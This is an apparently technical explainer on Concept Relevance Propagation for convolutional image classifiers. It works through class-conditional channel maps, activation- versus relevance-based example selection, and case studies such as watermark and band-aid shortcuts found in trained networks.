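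A longer chain of conditions isolates a longer path. The worked network with an additional layer, from the previous section, has u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), v = ReLU(x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(3u − 4v). At (1, 2), u = 3 and v = 2 contribute 9 and −8 to h₂. With conditions on y, h₂ and u, the relevance of 2 at h₂ becomes 18 at u, which the basic rule divides into 6 for x₁ and 12 for x₂. With v in place of u, the relevance at v is −16, which all goes to x₂. The two maps, (6, 12) and (0, −16), add up to (6, −4), the map for y and h₂ alone.

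The terms AND and OR are only an analogy. An OR adds signed numbers, so selected channels can cancel each other, as they can in an ordinary heatmap. An AND restricts the route that relevance takes and doesn't test whether both concepts are present. A classifier computes a "dog" score for every photograph, so the conditions "dog" and "fur" can produce a vivid map for a photograph of a cat.

### What the class adds

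For a given input, every rule in the previous section is linear in the relevance, because it multiplies a neuron's relevance by fractions that depend on the network's weights and activations but not on the relevance itself. Doubling the relevance that enters a layer therefore doubles the relevance that leaves it, and propagating the relevance of two neurons separately and then adding gives the same result as propagating both together.

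This has a surprising consequence for single neurons. Let m be the map that a neuron produces from a starting relevance of 1. If its activation is a, its unit map is a·m. If its relevance for some class is R, its class-conditional map is R·m. So, as long as both use the same rules below the neuron,

class-conditional unit map = (R / a) × unit map

For h₂ the factor is 2 for y and −1 for y₂. With the basic rule and no biases, this factor equals the gradient of the output with respect to the unit. Plotting programs usually scale the colours to the largest value in the map, so the two maps look either identical or the same with red and blue exchanged. For a single neuron, the class therefore determines only one number, which measures how much the neuron counted and in which direction. The pattern in the map depends only on the layers below.

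A channel consists of many neurons, and each has its own factor. Suppose a photograph shows a dog on the left and a cat on the right, and a fur channel has an activation of 2 at one position on each animal and 0 elsewhere. For simplicity, suppose the channel feeds directly into the outputs. The "dog" output weights the left position by 3 and the right by 0, while the "cat" output weights them by −1 and 3. In a real network, such differences would arise in later layers, which combine fur with nearby snouts or ears.

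| Where the map starts | Relevance on the dog | Relevance on the cat | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The channel's activations | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The "dog" output | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| The "cat" output | −2 | 6 | 4 |

The unit map marks both animals equally because both have fur. The map for "dog" leaves out the cat, and the map for "cat" shows the dog's fur as evidence against that class. For a channel, the class condition reweights positions, so comparing a class map with the unit map shows which of the places that excited the channel also mattered to the class. If the receptive fields of the active neurons don't overlap, both maps have the same pattern within each field, up to a factor. In late layers the fields overlap heavily, so a pixel's score mixes many factors and the maps can also differ in finer detail.

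The layers above determine whether the factors vary between positions. ResNets average each channel over all positions just before the last layer, so every position of a channel at that point has the same weight in a class score. With the basic rule, the class-conditional map there is again a rescaled unit map. The factors can vary in earlier layers of these networks, and also in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, because VGG-16's fully connected layers have separate weights for different positions.

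### Contributions of channels and regions

Adding up the scores in a class-conditional map gives the unit's contribution to the class score:

R(x | θ) = sum of Rᵢ(x | θ) over all inputs i

In the table, the fur channel contributes 6 to "dog" and 4 to "cat". Because the rules conserve relevance, the same totals appear in the channel's layer, so a program can rank all the channels without drawing any maps. A channel's total in its layer differs slightly from its total at the pixels if biases or the epsilon rule absorb relevance along the way.

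A channel's total relevance is easy to misjudge from the heatmap. Achtibat and colleagues compare channels they call "fur" and "eye" in the classification of a dog. The fur channel has more total relevance, but it is spread over much of the animal. The eye channel has a smaller total on far fewer pixels, so its score per pixel is higher and the eye appears bright red. In the ordinary heatmap, which adds the channels together, the eye looks more important than the fur.

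A total can also hide a strong but divided influence. A channel with a relevance of 6 in one place and −6 in another has a total of zero, the same as a channel that was never active. Restricting the sum to a region helps with this. For a set of pixels I, the regional relevance is

R_I(x | θ) = sum of Rᵢ(x | θ) over all i in I

In the example, the fur channel contributes −2 to "cat" in the dog's region and 6 in the cat's. Computing this sum for every channel over a bird's beak and sorting the results shows which channels the network used there. Achtibat and colleagues do the same for every patch of an image to draw what they call a concept atlas.

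In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used maps of hidden neurons to track which objects game-playing programs relied on during training. For each input, they selected the neurons in the last hidden layer that together accounted for at least 90 percent of the relevance, and computed an input map for each neuron. They multiplied each map by its neuron's relevance to the output and summed the scores over the pixels of each object, such as the paddle in Pong. They then averaged the results over 50 inputs.

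Multiplying each neuron's map by its relevance gives exactly the output-conditional maps if each map starts from a value of 1. If each map starts from the neuron's activation instead, the activation is counted twice and strongly active neurons get extra weight. In the worked network, h₁ has an activation of 4, a relevance of 4 and a unit map of (2, 2). Multiplying that map by the relevance gives (8, 8), but the correct map of h₁ for y is (2, 2).

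Since the rules are linear, the class-conditional maps of all the channels in a layer add up to the ordinary LRP map. For y, the maps are (2, 2) for h₁ and (6, −4) for h₂, which add up to (8, −2). This holds only if all the relevance passes through the layer, which skip connections can prevent. Unit maps also add up, but to a map of the layer's total activation rather than of a prediction.

Because channel maps are additive, comparing a few of them with the ordinary heatmap can show what they leave out. Achtibat and colleagues show the five most relevant channels in one layer of a VGG-16 for a photograph of a hedge maze. Four of them mark the paths and one marks the green texture of the hedges. The ordinary heatmap also shows relevance on the vegetation at the top and in the lower corners. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that other channels are responsible for those areas and would need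 to be examined too.

### Which lower-layer units feed a unit

The same bookkeeping shows where a unit's relevance goes in the layer below. For a channel j and a channel i one layer down, the program adds up all the relevance that neurons of j pass to neurons of i:

R(i←j) = sum of R((u,v,i)←(p,q,j)) over all positions (u, v) and (p, q)

Sorting the lower channels by this number puts those that most supported channel j first and those that opposed it last. In the rewritten network, h₂ passes 18 to u and −16 to v when y is the output, so u supported h₂ and v opposed it.

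The ranking applies to one input and one set of conditions. At (1, 0), v is zero and u accounts for all of h₂'s relevance, although the weights have not changed. Earlier methods drew graphs of a network's features from its weights or from average activations over a class, so they could not show differences between individual inputs.

Following a chain further down takes more backward passes, because LRP sums the relevance that a lower unit receives from several units above. Without a condition on h₁ or h₂, for example, u has a relevance of 24, and the total doesn't show that 18 came through h₂ and 6 through h₁. Achtibat and colleagues therefore run a separate backward pass for each lower-layer unit they want to break down, and draw the results as graphs of which channels feed which. Keeping the top three units at each step and following every branch takes three more passes for the first layer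 below the starting unit and nine for the next.

### Comparison with other maps of units

An enlarged activation grid, the simplest map of a channel, is much coarser than a unit map. In the last convolutional layers of VGG-16, the grid for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. But the neuron in that cell has a receptive field up to almost 200 pixels wide, and what excited it could be anywhere in that field. The enlarged grid shows the neuron's position, while a unit map traces its activation to particular pixels. The grid has the advantage of using no propagation rule, so none of its features can come from one.

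An activation grid also contains no information about the class. Achtibat and colleagues found several channels that respond to buttons and keys, with partly similar activation grids on the same photograph. When they conditioned the maps on the class "remote control", channels for round buttons had mostly positive relevance and a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a photograph of a laptop and the class "laptop", the signs were roughly reversed.

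Grad-CAM is a popular method that does take the class into account. For each channel, it computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the activation at every position and averages these gradients into one weight. It multiplies the channel's activation grid by that weight, adds up the channels, removes negative values and enlarges the result. Every position in a channel therefore gets the same weight. In the example with the dog and the cat, the gradients for "dog" are 3 at the dog and 0 at the cat. If these two active positions are the whole grid, the average is 1.5, and Grad-CAM assigns 3 to each animal. CRP assigns 6 to the dog and 0 to the cat. The totals agree, but Grad-CAM counts the cat's fur as evidence for "dog".

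If a network averages each channel just before its last layer, the gradients for a channel are the same at every position, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging them. People mostly apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, so in such networks its main disadvantage for a single channel is low resolution. Grad-CAM does not require a global pooling layer, because gradients can be averaged at any convolutional layer. Achtibat and colleagues list such a layer as a requirement, but that requirement applies to Grad-CAM's predecessor, CAM.

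Gradients can also produce maps of single units. The gradient of h₂ with respect to the inputs is (3, −1), and multiplying it by the input gives (3, −2), the same unit map as the basic rule. Multiplying that map by the gradient of y with respect to h₂, which is 2, gives the class-conditional map (6, −4). A program can mask gradients in a hidden layer just as it masks relevances, and Achtibat and colleagues accept in their comparison of methods that gradients provide scores for hidden units. Selecting units therefore doesn't by itself require LRP, which adds the choice of propagation rules.

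The informal demonstration by Olah and colleagues used a method of this kind, with a linear approximation of the relation between the input and the hidden layer. A later extension of TCAV combines it with Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients over a series of inputs. The extension scores how much a concept contributed to one prediction but, as far as Achtibat and colleagues know, does not compute a heatmap showing where the concept is in the image.

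### Software and cost

Achtibat and colleagues released their program as zennit-crp. It extends Zennit, a library that adds LRP to PyTorch, a Python framework for neural networks. PyTorch computes gradients by working backwards through a network's building blocks, called modules. According to Zennit's *Getting started* guide, the library overwrites each module's gradient so that the usual backward pass computes relevance instead. This only works if the model consists strictly of modules, including its activation functions, so someone whose network applies ReLU through a plain function call has to replace it with a module first.

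The *zennit crp* page on PyPI, the Python package index, gives a short example. The user chooses a composite of propagation rules and writes a condition that names layer `features.27`, channel 50 and output 1. The program returns the heatmap, the prediction, and the activations and relevances of every layer the user asked to record. A further command combines the recorded relevances for each channel, and sorting the results ranks the channels. The example treats each channel as one concept, but users can define their own groupings. If the model uses batch normalisation, which rescales activations, the example also merges that step into neighbouring layers before the attribution.

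There is also a Julia version. Julia-XAI's tutorial, *Concept Relevance Propagation*, applies the EpsilonPlusFlat composite to LeNet-5, a small digit classifier. On this network, the composite uses the flat rule in the first layer, the positive-only rule in the second convolutional layer and the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers. The user picks one layer and either lists channels by number or requests the most relevant ones, such as the top five. The examples in both packages use this composite, so a user who copies either will get maps without negative shares in most convolutional layers.

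One ordinary backward pass gives the relevance of every channel in every layer, so ranking the channels takes almost no more computation than producing an LRP heatmap. Each channel's map then needs its own backward pass, although a program can process several as a batch. A complete set for one of VGG-16's late layers would take 512 passes, but users usually want maps for only the top few channels. Achtibat and colleagues describe explanations for the most relevant channels as nearly instantaneous and say a complete concept atlas takes seconds.

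Finding example images takes longer, because the program has to process a whole dataset and record which images rank highest for each channel. According to PyPI, this takes 30 minutes for VGG-16 and the ImageNet test set on a Titan RTX, a high-end graphics card from 2018. The search needs to run only once for a given model, dataset and composite, and its results can be reused with every later map.

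## Choosing example inputs by activation or by relevance

A map of a channel shows which part of a photograph produced the channel's activation, but not which feature of that part. If the map marks the red patch on a woodpecker's head, the channel may respond to the colour red, to small round spots or to birds' heads. Other images can help distinguish these possibilities. If the channel also activates strongly on a fire engine and a strawberry, and its maps mark the red areas in both, colour is the most likely explanation.

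The comparison works only if the images differ enough. When Achtibat and colleagues collected reference examples for two channels of a bird classifier, most showed whole birds, often of one species, so they shared many features. After they added ImageNet photographs to the pool, the examples for one channel shared only a red spot, and those for the other shared only a texture of small dots.

The example images for a unit are usually the top-ranked ones, so they depend partly on the ranking criterion. Activation maximisation (ActMax) ranks images by how active the unit is, and relevance maximisation (RelMax) ranks them by how much relevance the unit receives for a prediction.

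### Sums and maxima

A channel produces a whole grid of activations for each image, and a ranking needs a single number. ActMax uses either the sum or the maximum of the grid:

T(x) = sum of zᵢ(x) over all neurons i in the channel

T(x) = largest zᵢ(x) in the channel

The program computes this number for every image in a dataset, sorts the images and keeps the top few, often eight. Sorting by the sum favours images where the pattern covers a large area or occurs many times, while sorting by the maximum favours images with one strong instance, which may be a small detail. For a channel with four neurons, an image with activations of 2, 2, 2 and 2 ranks above one with 5, 0, 0 and 0 by the sum, but below it by the maximum.

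RelMax replaces the activations with relevances:

T(x) = sum of Rᵢ(x | θ) over all neurons i in the channel

T(x) = largest Rᵢ(x | θ) in the channel

As before, θ is the set of conditions, which includes the output class. For this class, the user can choose each image's true class, the network's predicted class, or one fixed class for the whole dataset. A channel therefore has a different RelMax ranking for every class, whereas its activations don't depend on the class.

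The choice between sum and maximum can change what a channel appears to respond to. For channel 323 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, three of the four rankings produced underwater and other maritime scenes, but ranking by maximum activation produced mostly dog legs with long fur. For channel 126 in the layer before, three rankings produced bow ties and neckties, but ranking by summed activation produced round shapes and orange objects. Achtibat and colleagues attribute these differences to the size of the pattern. Water usually covers much of a photograph, while a bow tie covers little, and a criterion that doesn't suit the pattern's size tends to select odd cases.

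The paper also compares the example sets across all the convolutional layers of VGG-16. The sets that RelMax chose by sum and by maximum overlapped more than the corresponding ActMax sets, so the paper describes RelMax as more robust. Part of the extra overlap probably comes from a smaller pool of candidates, since RelMax favours images in which the channel supported the class. Agreement between two rankings also doesn't make either of them right. The dog legs produced channel 323's strongest single activations in the dataset. The paper treats them as misleading because the channel is, on average, most relevant for classes such as "scuba diver" and "tiger shark", so it already uses relevance as the standard.

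### Why the two rankings differ

A unit can be strongly active on an image without affecting the output, because another unit cancels its contribution. Suppose units a and b feed an output neuron y = ReLU(a − 2b). The table lists the relevance of a for three images under two propagation rules.

| Image | a | b | y | Relevance of a, basic rule | Relevance of a, positive-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
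| A | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 |

On image A, b contributes −6 and outweighs a, so y is zero and there is no relevance to divide. On image B, a contributes 2 and b contributes −1, so y is 1 and the relevance of a under the basic rule is 2/1 × 1 = 2. In a dataset of just A and B, ActMax picks A and RelMax picks B.

The ranking of image C also depends on the propagation rule. Under the basic rule, the relevance of a equals its full contribution whenever y is active, so C ranks first even though its output is close to zero. In this network, RelMax with the basic rule therefore ranks images by activation, except that images with an output of zero go last. The positive-only rule distributes only the output that remains after b has lowered it, so B ranks first. Achtibat and colleagues use a composite with the positive-only rule in nearly all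 convolutional layers, and a different composite could produce different examples for the same channel.

In a real network, relevance also depends on everything in the layers above. For one channel of a ResNet, Achtibat and colleagues compared each neuron's average activation with its average relevance and found a correlation of only 0.111. For one strongly active neuron, the correlation between activation and relevance across images was 0.547, so a linear relationship with activation accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in relevance. The second correlation matters more for choosing example images because it compares images, while the first compares positions within a channel. These results show that activation and relevance can diverge, but they cover only one channel and one neuron, so they don't show how often this happens.

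Achtibat and colleagues compared the ActMax and RelMax example sets for more channels. When they ranked by sums, fewer than 30% of the images on average appeared in both sets. Two sets can show the same feature even when they share few images. For example, nearly every photograph contains a red stripe somewhere, so two rankings for a red-stripe channel in an early layer could pick entirely different photographs that all show red stripes. Low overlap is better evidence of a real difference in late layers, where few images contain a given pattern.

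### Cropping and masking the examples

A whole photograph contains many things besides the one that activated the channel, so Achtibat and colleagues show only a small part of it. They find the neuron in the channel with the highest activation or relevance, use the flat rule to outline that neuron's receptive field, and crop the photograph to the outline.

In late layers the crop can still contain most of the photograph, so the program also computes a unit map for it. It smooths the map with a Gaussian filter, which averages each score with those of its neighbours, and blacks out the crop wherever the smoothed score is below 40 percent of the map's maximum. For RelMax examples, the program can use a class-conditional map instead.

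These crops and maps can overturn a viewer's first impression. One set of examples contained a bird with a bright red dot on its head and a drilling machine giving off a blue spark. The maps instead marked the stripes on the bird's breast and the hair-like sparks to the right of the machine. Achtibat and colleagues admit that the dot and the spark had distracted them too. The images in another set shared the colours orange and red, but one showed a field of flowers. Its crop and map showed that the activation came from some red and orange pots near the bottom left corner.

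Masking can also hide part of what a channel responds to. If a channel responds to a wheel next to a window, and the highest scores are 10 on the wheel and 3 on the window, the 40 percent threshold, which was chosen for readability, removes the window, and the masked examples show only wheels. Masking alone doesn't test whether the visible part would activate the channel by itself. That would require running the masked image through the network again.

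### Vehicles, fruit and reptiles

Channel 350 is in the second-to-last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The images that activate it most show brightly coloured cars and vegetables with a coarse surface pattern. Of the ten classes with the highest average activation, eight are vehicles, such as "ambulance", "minibus" and "fire truck", and the other two are "banana" and "artichoke". These examples suggest that the channel has two meanings, vehicles and coarsely patterned food.

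When the images are ranked by relevance instead, the top ones are mostly grey. The channel receives the most relevance for the classes "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile". Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the network uses the coarse-pattern part of the channel mainly to recognise reptiles. In their reading, bananas and artichokes resemble reptile scales in structure but activate the channel more strongly because of their strong colours.

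They support this with the channel's share of the relevance in its layer. For the top RelMax image, an alligator, channel 350 ranks second, with 5.1 percent of the total absolute relevance. For the top ActMax image, an ambulance, it ranks 27th, with 0.8 percent. This confirms that the image that most activates a channel need not be one where the channel is highly relevant. But it is weak evidence that RelMax identifies the channel's use correctly, because RelMax selected the alligator image for the channel's high relevance. An independent test would be to switch off the channel and compare how far the scores for "alligator" and "ambulance" fall.

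In a network's first layer, the weights offer an independent check on what the example images suggest. Achtibat and colleagues studied channels 38 and 55 in the first layer of a ResNet34 trained on bird species. Choosing examples by activation gives green images for both channels. Choosing by relevance gives yellow images for channel 55, and on a bird with green and yellow parts, the channel's relevance peaks on the yellow feathers. Both channels have large positive weights for green light, which explains the green images, but channel 38 also has strongly negative weights for red, while channel 55 has strongly negative weights for blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so it strongly activates channel 55, while its red part suppresses channel 38. Tests with patches of uniform colour also show this difference, as adding red to a green patch sharply lowers the activation of channel 38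 but barely changes that of channel 55.

The ActMax examples correctly showed that green excites channel 55 the most, but only the RelMax examples showed the property that distinguishes channel 55 from channel 38.

### Thin white lines and watermarks

The second case led to a discovery about the training data. Achtibat and colleagues examined a photograph of a safe that a VGG-16 with batch normalisation had classified correctly. The ordinary heatmap marked a horizontal band across the middle, where there is a watermark. They added up each channel's relevance within the band, and channel 361 had one of the highest totals.

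The top images for channel 361 by activation show spider webs and animals' whiskers, so the channel seems to respond to thin white lines. The top images by activation for the other leading channels in the band did not suggest watermarks either. The top images for channel 361 by relevance, however, mostly show written characters.

Achtibat and colleagues then reversed the search to find the classes for which channel 361 receives the most relevance. Several, including "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener", contain photographs with similar watermarks in a delicate white font. The text is hard to see, which may be why nobody removed these photographs from the dataset. Class-conditional maps for the channel highlighted the characters. The network had apparently learned that faint white writing makes these classes more likely. Researchers call this a Clever Hans feature, after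 a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner.

Achtibat and colleagues tested how much the safe's classification depended on the watermark. They took the 20 channels with the most relevance in the watermark's region, set each channel's activation to zero one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its four leading classes. They found that these channels contributed to the prediction "safe" but were not decisive. They infer that the network would also work correctly on safes without watermarks, but a test on a single photograph can't establish this. Zeroing a channel also removes everything else the channel detects, so editing the watermark out of the photograph would be a cleaner test.

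The search by class also turned up legitimate uses of channel 361. For "puma", the maps marked the animal's whiskers, and for "spider web", they marked the web. Deleting the channel to stop the network from using watermarks could therefore harm its recognition of pumas and spider webs. Achtibat and colleagues suggest a correction that applies only to the affected classes.

### Inputs that relevance hides

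Channel 361 also shows the main objection to RelMax. Someone who saw only its top images by relevance might call it a text detector. That describes its most prominent use on ImageNet but leaves out the whiskers and webs that activate it most. Its top images by activation suggest "thin white lines", which covers text, whiskers and webs. RelMax ranks inputs by what the unit contributes to a chosen output, so inputs that activate the unit without supporting that output rank lower, even though they help show what drives the unit.

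RelMax also works poorly for a unit that lowers the chosen class's score. In the earlier worked network, the second output, y₂ = h₁ − h₂, falls as h₂ rises, so under the basic rule h₂ has negative relevance for y₂ when it is active and zero relevance when it is inactive. Ranking from highest to lowest relevance therefore puts the images on which h₂ is inactive first, and these don't show what h₂ responds to. Sorting from lowest to highest solves the problem, but the user has to know to do this.

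A further bias comes from the output score, which is the relevance that LRP starts with. If a channel receives 5 percent of the relevance on two images whose outputs are 20 and 10, its relevance is 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second. RelMax therefore prefers images that the network classifies with a high score. Achtibat and colleagues regard this as useful, since it keeps out images that the network handles badly. It becomes an obstacle when someone adds photographs from another dataset. To remove the bias, they divide each relevance by the sum of the absolute relevances in its layer:

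R_norm = R / (sum of |Rₖ| over all neurons k in the layer)

When ImageNet photographs were added to the pool for a bird classifier, this brought more of them to the top. However, images the network barely recognises can then rank highly too.

Splitting the ranking by class helps with the objection. For channel 457 of a VGG-16, the mixed RelMax set shows many kinds of objects. The channel contributes most to the classes "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen", and separate sets for them show red berries, red stripes and the red skin on a hen's head. For channel 209, the sets for "thimble", "limpkin" (a speckled wading bird) and "chain mail" share a regular dotted texture. The program can build these sets without labels, because it can compute the relevance for "strawberry" on any photograph. The sets still leave out any input on which the channel is active but contributes to none of the selected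 classes.

Achtibat and colleagues recommend viewing the ActMax and RelMax sets together, as different perspectives on the same unit. They caution that the ActMax images may be extreme or even adversarial cases, which is a good reason not to treat them as typical. But a dataset photograph that excites a unit unusually strongly is still a real input, and a user checking for unexpected behaviour may want to see it. When the two sets agree, a description that fits both is fairly safe. When they differ, as for channel 361, the wider description should cover what excites the unit, and the narrower one should cover what the network mostly uses it for.

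Both methods take examples from the top of a ranking, so neither shows a unit's ordinary behaviour. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) labels each feature from its ten most activating examples, because the single top example may be untypical and weaker activations would add noise. One baseline in *Circuit Insights* (2025), a study of language models, goes further down the ranking and draws 15 examples at random from the top 1,000.

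### How well example images explain a unit

Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether images that strongly activate a channel help people predict its activation on other images. Participants reached 82 percent accuracy (±4 points) with synthesised images, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with real photographs from a dataset. The advantage of photographs held in most layers and for both experts and lay people. With only one synthesised image, accuracy was 65 percent, again lower than with one photograph.

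These results support using dataset examples over synthesised ones, but the dataset examples were chosen by activation. Participants also had to predict activation, so the task suited those examples. Testing RelMax examples would need a different task, such as predicting in which of two photographs the channel contributes more to the class score. Comparing selection by activation and by relevance on only one of these tasks would favour the method that chooses examples by the quantity participants predict.

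*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) proposes a stricter test for synthesised images. Participants see two manipulated images and say which activates the unit more strongly. The reasoning is that someone who knows what activates a unit should be able to predict how changing an image affects its activation. The same task could show whether people who have seen channel 361's examples expect the channel to respond to any white line or only to letters.

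Results from VGG-16 may not carry over to newer networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested how well people understood units in nine vision models, using the two most common ways of displaying them. Neither larger models nor larger training datasets made the units easier to understand, and the newest models tested seemed harder to interpret than older ones. Achtibat and colleagues also report from experience that channels are more distinct in VGG-type networks than in ResNets.

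Even in VGG-16, a channel can be hard to name from good examples. For a photograph of a koala, four of the five most relevant channels in one layer pointed to the animal's face, but the masked examples left it unclear whether three of these responded to the fur, the eye or both. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a way to flag such cases automatically. The method converts each example into a numerical representation of its content, then uses these representations to score how clear the common theme is and whether the set contains several distinct themes. User studies compared the scores with people's judgements.

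*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) tests proposed names for a neuron on new images. It selects the neuron's top 20 images by activation, clusters them and has a vision-language model propose a concept for each cluster. An image generator then produces pictures of each concept, and the method checks whether these activate the neuron. This provides a way to reject a bad name, which CRP lacks, but it tests only what activates the neuron, not what the network uses it for.

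*VITAL* (2025) comes closer to RelMax, but it synthesises images instead of selecting them. It matches the features of the synthetic image to those of real reference images. The background in real images also activates many features that don't affect the neuron under study, so the method multiplies each activation by its relevance to that neuron, which LRP can compute. Relevance is propagated from the neuron instead of an output class, so the method filters out features irrelevant to the neuron's activation but doesn't account for how the network uses the neuron.

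No published experiment seems to have compared how well people understand the same units from ActMax examples and from RelMax examples. The user study by Achtibat and colleagues showed participants RelMax examples together with CRP maps, so it can't show how much the examples alone contributed. The evidence for RelMax therefore comes mainly from individual channels. The yellow channel 55 is the best supported of these because its weights confirm the result.

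## What channel maps have shown, and how well people read them

Most of what researchers have learned from channel maps comes from case studies. Some of these provide stronger evidence because the researchers also changed the image or the network to check whether the feature they had named mattered.

### The Northern Flicker

The ordinary heatmap for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, mainly marks the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. Achtibat and colleagues ranked the channels in a middle layer of their ResNet34, which was trained on bird species, and named the leading ones after looking at their examples: "dots" (channels 210 and 130) on the torso, "red spot" (10) and "black eyes" (187) on the head, and a stripe-like texture (19) on the wings. When they added up the scores in each map, the dotted texture was the most relevant feature, although the heatmap highlights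 the head.

They then combined the maps into a concept atlas. The program divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike, and adds up each channel's relevance within each patch. It colours each patch by the channel with the largest sum, and a second picture shows the runner-up. For the flicker, "red spot" and "black eyes" lead on the head, and the two "dots" channels fill most of the upper body. Few people would have noticed from the heatmap that "red spot" is also the runner-up on the tail feathers, where the bird has another red stripe.

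The calculation gave channel 10 the second-largest share of relevance in the tail patch. Its name, "red spot", is an interpretation of its masked examples, which are all red. One caption in the supplement swaps the names of channels 10 and 130. Achtibat and colleagues also conclude that colour is an important cue for this prediction. That is plausible, but a more direct test would be to recolour the stripe and check whether the score for "Northern Flicker" falls.

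An atlas shows which channel is most relevant in each patch but not by how much. In another example, a VGG-16 classified a photograph as "tabby cat", and the heatmap showed a little relevance on some flowers at the bottom. The two most relevant channels in that region related to flowerpots and pasture, and they carried 6.1 and 5.4 percent of its relevance. An atlas would colour the whole region for the flowerpot channel, even though about 94 percent of the relevance went through other channels.

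Lists of the most relevant channels have a similar limitation, because they can leave out other channels that matter. A VGG-16 labelled an image of a man standing in water "swimming trunks", and the top five channels related to his upper body, skin and hair and to the water. None related to the trunks, which Achtibat and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies on the wrong features. In the tabby cat example, however, the most relevant channel had 5.8 percent of its layer's relevance, so the top five together had at most 29 percent. If the swimming trunks example is at all similar, a channel for trunks could easily be further down the list of the layer's 512 channels.

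### What feeds "animal on branch"

Achtibat and colleagues named channel 102 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 "animal on branch", which leaves open whether the animal, the branch or both drive it. Using a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, they traced the channel's relevance down through the two layers below, keeping the two largest contributors at each step. Some of these lower channels related to the branch ("wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby") and others to the plumage ("colourful feathers" and "colourful threads"), so both the branch and the bird contributed on this photograph.

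The same kind of graph can also be used to correct a channel's name. Another channel, "animal in dry grassland", contributed to the classification of a leopard. Although its name puts the animal first, most of its relevance came from channels for vegetation, such as "trees, leaves and grass", and a smaller part came from the leopard's spots.

These graphs do not show whether a channel needs all of its inputs. Channel 102 might respond almost as strongly to an empty branch as to one with a bird on it. Running photographs of empty branches through the network would show whether it does. People name the lower-layer channels by looking at examples too, so a graph with seven channels contains seven interpretations.

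### Buttons that count for and against a class

The button channels are a stronger case, because the main finding depends little on what people call them. Achtibat and colleagues first looked for channels that activate alike. To compare two channels, they ran the example images of both through the network. For each image, they treated the two activation grids as lists of numbers and calculated their cosine similarity, then averaged the results over the images. The similarity is 1 if the lists are proportional, as with (2, 0, 1) and (4, 0, 2), and 0 if the channels are never active at the same position.

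In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 with batch normalisation, this produced a cluster of channels around channel 446. Their examples show typewriter and laptop keys, telephone buttons, round dials and roofing shingles. Someone who wanted to simplify the network might merge these channels into one "button" channel.

The class-conditional maps suggest this would be a mistake. Channels 7 and 94, whose examples show round buttons, counted for "remote control" and against "laptop", while channel 357, whose examples show keyboard layouts, counted for "laptop" and against "remote control". Channel 446 had little effect on either class but was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard".

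The signs are measured, so they would stay the same if someone renamed channel 357 "small rectangles in rows". The explanation that the network tells the two devices apart by the shape of their buttons depends on the channel names, and the published comparison shows only one photograph per class. If the explanation is right, switching off channel 357 should lower the score for "laptop" on the laptop photograph and raise the score for "remote control" on the remote control photograph.

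### Band-aids in skin-lesion photographs

In the next case the researchers did intervene. ISIC 2019 is a collection of skin-lesion photographs, many of which also show a colourful band-aid. Earlier work had found that the band-aids influence models trained on these images. Achtibat and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to sort the lesions into diagnostic classes and used CRP to find where the network represents the band-aids. On a photograph with a yellow band-aid, channel 248 was the most relevant channel in the last convolutional layer, and its examples suggested the name "colourful band-aid". Channel 12, which they called "yellow", was the most relevant in the first layer. Both channels' maps had their largest values on the band-aid.

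They then transplanted a band-aid inside the network. They drew 160 photographs without band-aids at random and, in the last convolutional layer, blended in the activations from a photograph that had one:

new activation = old activation + α · (band-aid activation − old activation)

They applied this only at the positions the band-aid covered, and raised α gradually from 0 to 1. On average, the score for class 1 went up and the score for class 0 fell more than any other. The predicted class changed for some photographs. If the numbering follows the paper's order of diagnoses, class 0 is melanoma and class 1 is an ordinary mole, so the band-aid would make the network more likely to mistake a melanoma for a harmless mole.

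The reverse experiment took 25 photographs with band-aids and replaced the activations at the band-aid with the average activations from a picture of plain skin. The score for class 1 fell, again changing some predictions. Channels 248 and 506 gained relevance when the band-aid was inserted and lost it when the band-aid was removed. Inserting the band-aid in earlier layers had a similar effect.

Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the network uses band-aids, which a heatmap could only suggest. They don't show that channel 248 is responsible, because both experiments changed every channel within the masked area. The insertion also overwrote part of the original image's activations, possibly including some of the lesion's, so a transplanted patch of ordinary skin would have been a useful control. The change in channel 248's relevance adds little independent evidence, since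 we would expect replacing its activations with those from a band-aid to change its relevance anyway.

### Objects and their backgrounds

Segmentation networks assign a class to every pixel, and detection networks draw a box around each object and name it. Ordinary heatmaps are often uninformative for these networks because they look much like the predicted outline. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) adapted CRP to both tasks in a method called L-CRP. Relevance starts from the class score of one chosen box in detection, and from the scores of all the pixels the network assigned to the chosen class in segmentation.

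These datasets include the correct outlines of the objects, so a program can measure how much a channel draws on the background without anyone having to name the channel. The context score is the share of a channel's positive relevance that lies outside the object, averaged over several images. If a channel has 10 units of positive relevance in an image and 3 of them lie outside the object, its score for that image is 0.3.

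In the detection network YOLOv6, the channels through which the background contributed to "person" related to kites, horses, beaches and the water around surfboards. A channel's context score can differ between classes. For example, one channel responds to a wave-like texture, which is part of the object in a bird's feathers or a bed's blanket but part of the background in the water around a boat.

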